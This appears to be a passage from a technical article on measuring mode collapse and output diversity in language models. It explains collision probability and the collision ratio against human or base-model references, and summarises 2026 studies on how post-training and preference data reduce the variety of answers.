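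3. When the answer is finished, multiply all the values of w together.

The average of these products is θ. If the model gives an answer probability p(y), this method draws it with probability p(y)² divided by its product, so multiplying by the product and summing over all answers gives Σ p(y)². In the 300-token example, w is always 2^−0.5, so every answer's product is exactly 2^−150 and one sample is enough.

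Real answers vary much more. To control this variation, Power-SMC generates many answers in parallel, occasionally dropping those with low weights and duplicating those with high weights. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) uses this kind of decoding to estimate the Rényi entropy of whole answers.

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports a proof from the Power-SMC work that sampling at this temperature minimises the variance locally, one token at a time. It can still be a poor choice for the whole answer. In the A and B example, it chooses B only 1.2% of the time, although B supplies most of θ. The method also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, so it is mainly useful for open models.

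### When the probabilities are the wrong ones

Using probabilities gives the right θ only if they belong to the outputs we want to compare. This condition can fail in several ways.

Models can often produce the same text from different token sequences, such as "oak" as one token or as "o" followed by "ak". The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, but multiplying the sampled tokens' probabilities gives the probability of only one. Averaging these products therefore gives the θ of token sequences, which can be lower than the θ of the text.

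Many services also truncate the distribution before sampling, by removing unlikely tokens and rescaling the rest. If the reported probabilities come from before this step, they differ from the ones used for sampling. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the service removes the last one. The other two then have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the true θ is 0.56. Averaging the original probabilities over the samples gives 0.5, which is neither the true value nor the θ of 0.46 before truncation. A temperature setting causes the same problem if the reported probabilities don't include it.

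Reasoning models write hidden text before they answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. A sample gives the answer's probability after only one of those chains. If half the chains always lead to "oak" and half always lead to "maple", every answer has probability 1 given its own reasoning, while θ is 0.5. With an open model, one can instead compute each answer's probability given the reasoning from a different sample. The answer and the reasoning are then independent, so the average is θ, for the same reason that the between-replicate estimator works.

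Matching by meaning is similarly difficult because the probability that an answer means "oak" is the sum of the probabilities of "Oak", "An oak" and every longer way of saying it. Using the probability of the sampled text alone gives θ for exact matches, which is a lower bound on θ for matches by meaning.

And many APIs don't return probabilities at all.

### What to do in practice

1. Collect about 50 samples and count the matches. If there are some, use the planning rule to choose the final sample size. If there are none, calculate the upper bound. It may already answer the question, for example if the claim is only that two users rarely get the same text.

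2. If the bound is not enough, consider asking for a shorter output, such as a title instead of a story. This changes the prompt, so the result applies only to titles. A model might reuse the same few titles for very different stories. Comparing the openings of the full stories keeps the original prompt, but the result then applies only to openings.

3. If one part of the answer matters most, such as a recommendation or a final number, extract it and compare that. The prompt stays the same, and θ is the chance that two users get the same recommendation or number.

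4. If the exact text matters, use the model's probabilities, provided that they match the way the service samples. For long answers, check whether a few samples dominate the average.

5. If none of these fits the question, average a similarity kernel over the pairs and say that the quantity has changed. Gong and colleagues show that their kernel average θ_k is never below θ, and it also has a minimum of its own. With h = 0.5, it can't fall below e^−2, or 0.135, so 1/θ_k can't exceed 7.4 even if no two outputs ever match. The result should be reported as an average similarity, together with the kernel and its settings.

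## Comparing the result with a reference

A high θ is appropriate when a prompt has one correct answer, such as the chemical symbol for gold, but not when it has many acceptable answers, such as a request for a joke. A high θ therefore counts as mode collapse only when it exceeds the θ of a suitable reference distribution.

The collision ratio compares the two:

R = θ_model ÷ θ_ref

If R is 1, the model repeats itself as often as the reference does. An R above 1 means mode collapse, and an R below 1 means the opposite, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion. R also equals the reference's effective number of outputs divided by the model's, so a model with R = 2 has half as many effective outputs as the reference.

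Since θ_model is at most 1, R is at most 1/θ_ref. If 98% of people give the same answer to a question, θ_ref is at least 0.96 and R can't exceed 1.04, however repetitive the model is. R can be larger for open questions. In the One-Word Census, 95% of the models' answers for a tree were "oak", which gives a pooled θ of about 0.90. Only 31% of the undergraduates listed oak first. If oak was their most common first answer, the undergraduates' θ was between 0.10 and 0.29, so R is somewhere between 3 and 9.

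R has sampling error from both the model and the reference. When both errors are small and independent, the squared relative error of R is roughly the sum of the two squared relative errors, so two estimates with 20% errors give a ratio with a 28% error. R also tends to be slightly too high because its denominator is an estimate. If the reference sample contains no matches, R can't be calculated, but dividing θ_model by the upper bound on θ_ref gives a lower bound on R.

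### Choosing a reference

Human answers are the obvious reference when a model writes for people or stands in for them. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) asked 173 students for their impressions of five US cities, then collected a similar number of responses from each combination of model and settings. If θ for these students were 0.01, 173 answers would estimate it with an error of 8% to 46%, depending on how unevenly the answers were distributed. Each student could give up to four impressions per city, so the estimate should use only pairs of impressions from different students.

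The choice of people in the reference also matters. A model told to answer as a 70-year-old woman from Texas should be compared with similar people. Pooling everyone would usually make the reference more varied, just as pooling prompts lowers θ, and so make the model look more repetitive.

An earlier model can show whether a new version has become more repetitive, but the earlier model may not have had the right amount of variety either. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines and compared the grammar with that of the real articles. In sentence structure, human writers were more varied than any of the models. But in lexical types, which classify words by their grammatical behaviour, the older models were more varied than the journalists. The newer models were less varied than either, so they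 look more collapsed against the older models than against people. (The older models continued a text, while the newer ones followed instructions, so the prompts differed too.)

Another possible reference is the base model, which is the model before post-training, in which its developer trains it to follow instructions and please users. Comparing the two shows how post-training changed the variety of answers, but base models also produce more wrong and incoherent answers, which add unwanted variety.

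When a task calls for a uniform choice among K valid options, such as picking a random digit, θ_ref is 1/K and no reference sample is needed. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offered models four empty options, for which θ_ref is 0.25, and most models systematically preferred option C.

A uniform reference over K options has the lowest possible θ, 1/K, so a model that gives only valid answers can't have an R below 1. Only the uniform distribution reaches this minimum, so R = 1 proves that the model's distribution matches the reference. With any other reference, R can fall below 1, and R = 1 doesn't prove that the distributions match.

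### Why an imperfect copy can be too repetitive or too varied

Skobelev and colleagues studied what happens to R when a model learns from samples from the reference distribution. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

Let pᵢ be the reference probability of output i, and qᵢ the model's probability after training. The training examples are a random sample, so repeating the whole process would give a somewhat different qᵢ each time. Write its average over many repetitions as pᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is the bias. The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, so the average θ of the trained model is

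Σ var(qᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ + bᵢ)² = θ_ref + Σ var(qᵢ) + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The gap between the model and the reference therefore has three parts. The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they can only shift the result towards mode collapse. The last part, which Skobelev and colleagues call the alignment between target and bias, is positive when the model mostly overestimates common outputs and negative when it mostly underestimates them.

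Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its θ is 0.38. If training always produces a model with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the variance is zero, the squared bias adds 0.02 and the alignment adds 0.06, so θ is 0.46. If training instead always produces 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the squared bias is again 0.02, but the alignment is −0.06, so θ is 0.34. The two models are equally far from the reference, but the first repeats itself more often than the reference and the second less often.

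A model without bias is too repetitive on average, because the variance in its probabilities raises θ. For example, if a model copied the frequencies in its training examples, its θ would equal the plug-in estimate, which is too high on average.

### A limit on the gap

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the reference must have a similar θ. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

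KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is the average, over outputs drawn from the reference, of how much higher the log probability is under the reference than under the model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss called cross-entropy, and KL is the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The result is

|θ_model − θ_ref| ≤ √KL

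The proof uses the fact that θ is the probability of an event, that two independent outputs match. For any event, the probabilities under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. The event involves pairs of outputs, whose KL divergence is twice that of single outputs, so the two values of θ differ by at most the square root of the single-output KL divergence. The same argument works for the average of a similarity kernel.

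With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and model probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.047 and its square root is 0.22. The collision probabilities differ by 0.08, so the bound holds but is loose.

The bound is of little use for long outputs, because KL adds up over tokens. If each token contributes 0.01, a one-token answer has a bound of 0.1, but a 300-token answer has a total KL of 3 and a bound of 1.7. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.7 rules nothing out. A small absolute gap can also correspond to a large ratio. If θ_ref is 0.001, a gap of 0.1 allows an R of about 100. If a service truncates the distribution before sampling, any reference output that it removes makes KL infinite.

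### Synthetic languages, surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues first tested the theory on two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 training-set sizes. These repetitions let them measure the variance and the bias separately.

In the first language, each word depended on the previous 16, and the models started from random weights. Their outputs were far too varied before training, with an average R of about 0.24, and still too varied after training on the smallest sets. With most of the larger training sets, the variance and squared bias outweighed the negative alignment, and the models became too repetitive.

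For the second language, the models had first learned to favour 32 common words, so they started with an R of about 5.2. After training on 500 sequences, R was still about 4.5. By then the alignment had become negative, and most of the excess came from variance between training runs. The alignment was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and even there it accounted for at most 31% of the excess. A model's starting point therefore doesn't determine which kind of error it will make after training. (The two settings also differed in language and model size, so they don't isolate the effect of the starting point.)

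The second experiment used human answers from three large surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the US, and the World Values Survey, with respondents from 22 countries. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. Skobelev and colleagues estimated θ_ref with the pair-count estimator, using at least 60 respondents from the same demographic group for each question. Each survey had between 8,015 and 18,270 combinations of question and group.

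The model's θ was calculated from the probabilities of the option letters, without drawing samples. This removes the model's sampling error but ignores any probability on other replies. The result may not apply to a chat product that answers in sentences.

The four models were small and had already been through post-training. Before any fine-tuning on survey answers, their median R was:

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
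|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |

Three of the four models were clearly too repetitive on every survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, the median R was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. With the largest training sets, it was between 0.99 and 1.02.

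Small training sets could move R further from 1. The smaller Qwen model's median R on the General Social Survey started near 1 and rose as high as 2.22 before falling again.

The human reference included people whose answers the models had trained on. When Skobelev and colleagues compared the models only with respondents whose answers they had not used for training or validation, the median R after full training was still between 1.03 and 1.08. But the models had trained on other people's answers to the same questions. The result shows that the models can learn how much answers vary on a question they have trained on, which is easier than predicting the variation on a new question.

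The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming contest problems. Complete programs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues used a similarity kernel. They turned each program into a tree representing its structure, ignoring comments and variable names. To compare two programs, they counted the insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other, divided the count by the total size of both trees, and subtracted the result from 1. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems.

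Before fine-tuning, the median R was 1.04 and 1.64 for the two Gemma models, and 0.74 and 0.84 for the two Qwen models. After fine-tuning on human solutions, it was between 0.92 and 1.00 for all four.

The Qwen models may not have really started out more varied than people. Only 43% of one model's programs and 14% of the other's were valid Python, and the comparison left out the rest. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so mistakes may have added to the models' variety. CodeNet also includes several accepted versions of the same program by the same person, which makes the human programs look more alike and lowers R.

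### How post-training reduces diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the base model as the reference. They studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a version after every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used an embedding model to measure the average distance in meaning between answers.

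The usual post-training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, for example by passing an automatic check. Karouzos and colleagues compared a version that reasons before answering (Think), one that answers directly (Instruct), and a group that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning (RL-Zero). This table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

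| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The change looks larger in these percentages than in R. The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think, so average similarity rose from 0.68 to 0.88, which gives an R of 1.3 for this kernel. Both measures are correct, but R cannot rise much when a kernel's minimum similarity is high.

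Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million answers written by just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This fits the theory of Skobelev and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the diversity of its training data, so human answers can make it more varied and answers from two similar models can make it less so.

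Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison on six tasks with checkable answers, using only the correct ones. About 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on maths, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test.

The comparison also depends on the matching rule. In story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Post-training could therefore lower θ for exact text while raising it for meaning.

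Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The Think results show the opposite pattern. Both could be right, since DPO has little diversity left to remove when narrow training data has already made the answers similar.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the preference data. They argue that human raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar text even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to judge the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. The estimated weight of this effect was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with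 another, each with an error of 0.07. But probable text may also be clearer, so some of the preference could be justified.

Their argument for why this bias causes mode collapse starts from the reward that the model learns to maximise. They write it as the true value of the answer plus α times its log probability under the base model, where α is the strength of the bias. Training also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with strength β. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

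(base probability)^γ × e^(true value/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so the base probabilities are raised to the power γ and renormalized. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature on whole answers. If γ is 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and θ rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

More data would not remove this effect, because the objective favours a narrower distribution. The guarantee from Skobelev and colleagues applies when the training data comes from the reference and the model learns it accurately. It doesn't cover preference training, whose best solution may be far from the reference. But typicality bias can't directly explain the 62% loss in Think, which happened before preference training.

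Researchers also disagree about remedies. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how the model is used can't fix the problem alone, since turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore any diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for five answers with their probabilities recovers about two thirds of the base model's diversity. But asking for a list changes the prompt, so the gain doesn't mean that θ fell for the original request.

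### When every valid answer should be equally likely

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the token probabilities. They tested 14 models, partly on tasks with a known set of equally good answers, such as naming a random US state or producing random digits. On a similar task, naming a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile".

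They say a model has poor order calibration if it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, and poor shape calibration if it gives a few valid tokens far too much probability. When Llama-3.1-8B named a state, it ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Keeping exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, at a suitable temperature, produced only valid answers with nearly equal probabilities. In story writing, however, many valid tokens ranked below invalid ones, so no cutoff could keep all the valid tokens and exclude the invalid ones.

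Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it moves much of the probability to invalid tokens. Small deviations from the reference also compound over a sequence. If each random digit has an R of 1.5 and the digits are independent, R is 3.4 for a three-digit output and 58 for a ten-digit output. Values of R for short and long outputs are therefore not comparable.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues present lack of diversity as a general failure, while Skobelev and colleagues find that models can vary either too little or too much. Much of this difference comes from the reference. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity only among valid answers that should all be equally likely, so their test can't show that a model is too varied. Skobelev and colleagues use human survey answers, which are uneven, so a model's answers can be more or less varied than the reference.

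Inconsistent use of the word "base" adds to the confusion. Skobelev and colleagues use it for models that had already been post-trained but that they had not yet fine-tuned themselves, while Karouzos and colleagues use it for models before any post-training. A model can lose much of its diversity in post-training and still give answers as varied as people's on some questions, which may be true of the smaller Qwen model.

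### What θ misses about rare outputs

Even with a well-chosen reference, R compares only θ, and very different distributions can have the same θ. Suppose one model has ten equally likely outputs, and another gives one output 32% of the time and spreads the remaining probability over a vast number of others. Both have a θ of about 0.1, so R is about 1 whichever is the reference. But the first model can only ever produce ten different outputs, while the second produces something new about two thirds of the time.

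Srivastava shows how far such properties can diverge in practice. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds, and repeated this with different temperatures for generating the training text, but always measured the resulting models with the same sampling settings. Here θ is the chance that two words picked from the model's text are the same, so it measures vocabulary variety rather than agreement between answers.

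Training at low temperatures reduced every measure of diversity, and training at high temperatures increased them all. But the change from loss to gain happened at a different temperature for each measure:

| Measure | Rényi order | Temperature at which loss turns into gain |
|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy, based on the share of the most common word | ∞ | 0.927 |
| Collision entropy, based on θ | 2 | 0.962 |
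| Shannon entropy | 1 | 0.997 |
| Number of different words | 0 | 1.035 |

Between the first and last of these temperatures, the vocabulary shrinks while the most common word becomes less dominant. Temperature 1, a common default, lies in this range. After nine rounds at temperature 1, the first 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words, but the collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, so θ had almost halved. Someone who looked only at θ would conclude that the model had become much more diverse.

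The ten most common words, such as "the", account for the whole fall in θ. "The" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. The model also became worse at predicting human text, and its perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) rose to 3.8 times its previous value. But the same split between vocabulary and θ appeared after training on human text, when prediction improved, so the split is not a reliable sign of quality.

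These exact temperatures come from interpolation and apply only to this model. The full order held in every other setting where Srivastava could locate all four crossings, though one crossing was very uncertain in Hindi. The order reversed for three-word phrases.

### Three numbers instead of one

Srivastava recommends reporting several orders of entropy for a stated amount of text, along with a separate measure of quality. For repeated answers to a prompt, three numbers give most of the same information: the share of the most common output, the collision probability θ, and the share of samples whose output occurs only once. The last, known as the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance that the next sample will be an output not yet seen.

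| Source of 50 samples | Share of the most common output | θ | Share of samples that occur once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely outputs (expected) | 10% | 0.10 | under 1% |
| One output at 32%, the rest almost never repeated (expected) | 32% | 0.10 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6's passwords (observed) | 36% | 0.127 | 52% |

The first two rows have the same θ but are easy to tell apart by the other columns. Claude's passwords are much closer to the second row, with one dominant password and many rare ones.

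The first column tends to overstate the share of the most common output. With ten equally likely outputs, chance would usually make one of them appear eight or nine times in 50 samples, giving an estimated share of about 17% instead of 10%. One solution is to identify the most common output in half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. The share of samples that occur once, in the last column, usually falls as the sample grows, so the model and the reference need equal sample sizes.

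### Equal repetition, different answers

Two distributions can have the same values for all three numbers and still favour different outputs. If people answer "oak" 90% of the time and "maple" 10%, while a model does the reverse, θ is 0.82 for both and R is 1, but a person and the model give the same answer only 18% of the time.

In the survey experiment, the smaller Qwen model had a median R between 0.99 and 1.10 before fine-tuning, which looks nearly perfect. Yet at that stage the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey, meaning that almost a third of the model's probability would have had to move to other answers to match them. After full fine-tuning, the distance was between 0.06 and 0.11.

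Comparing the model's answers directly with the reference answers reveals this kind of mismatch. The squared distance D² that detects changes in a model works equally well here, with the reference in place of the second version. In the oak and maple example, it is 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 1.28, compared with zero for identical distributions. The two samples already collected for R are enough to estimate it.

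Matching the reference may not be desirable. Suppose 60% of people think the capital of Australia is Canberra and 40% think it is Sydney, so θ_ref is 0.52. A model that always answers "Canberra" and one that always answers "Sydney" both have an R of 1.9, although the first is better than the human reference and the second is worse. People also often choose the same few passwords, so a password generator with an R of 1 against human passwords would be a bad one.

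A model can also stay close to a varied reference by continuing to make the reference's mistakes. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt. Think, which had lost most of its diversity, solved 93%.
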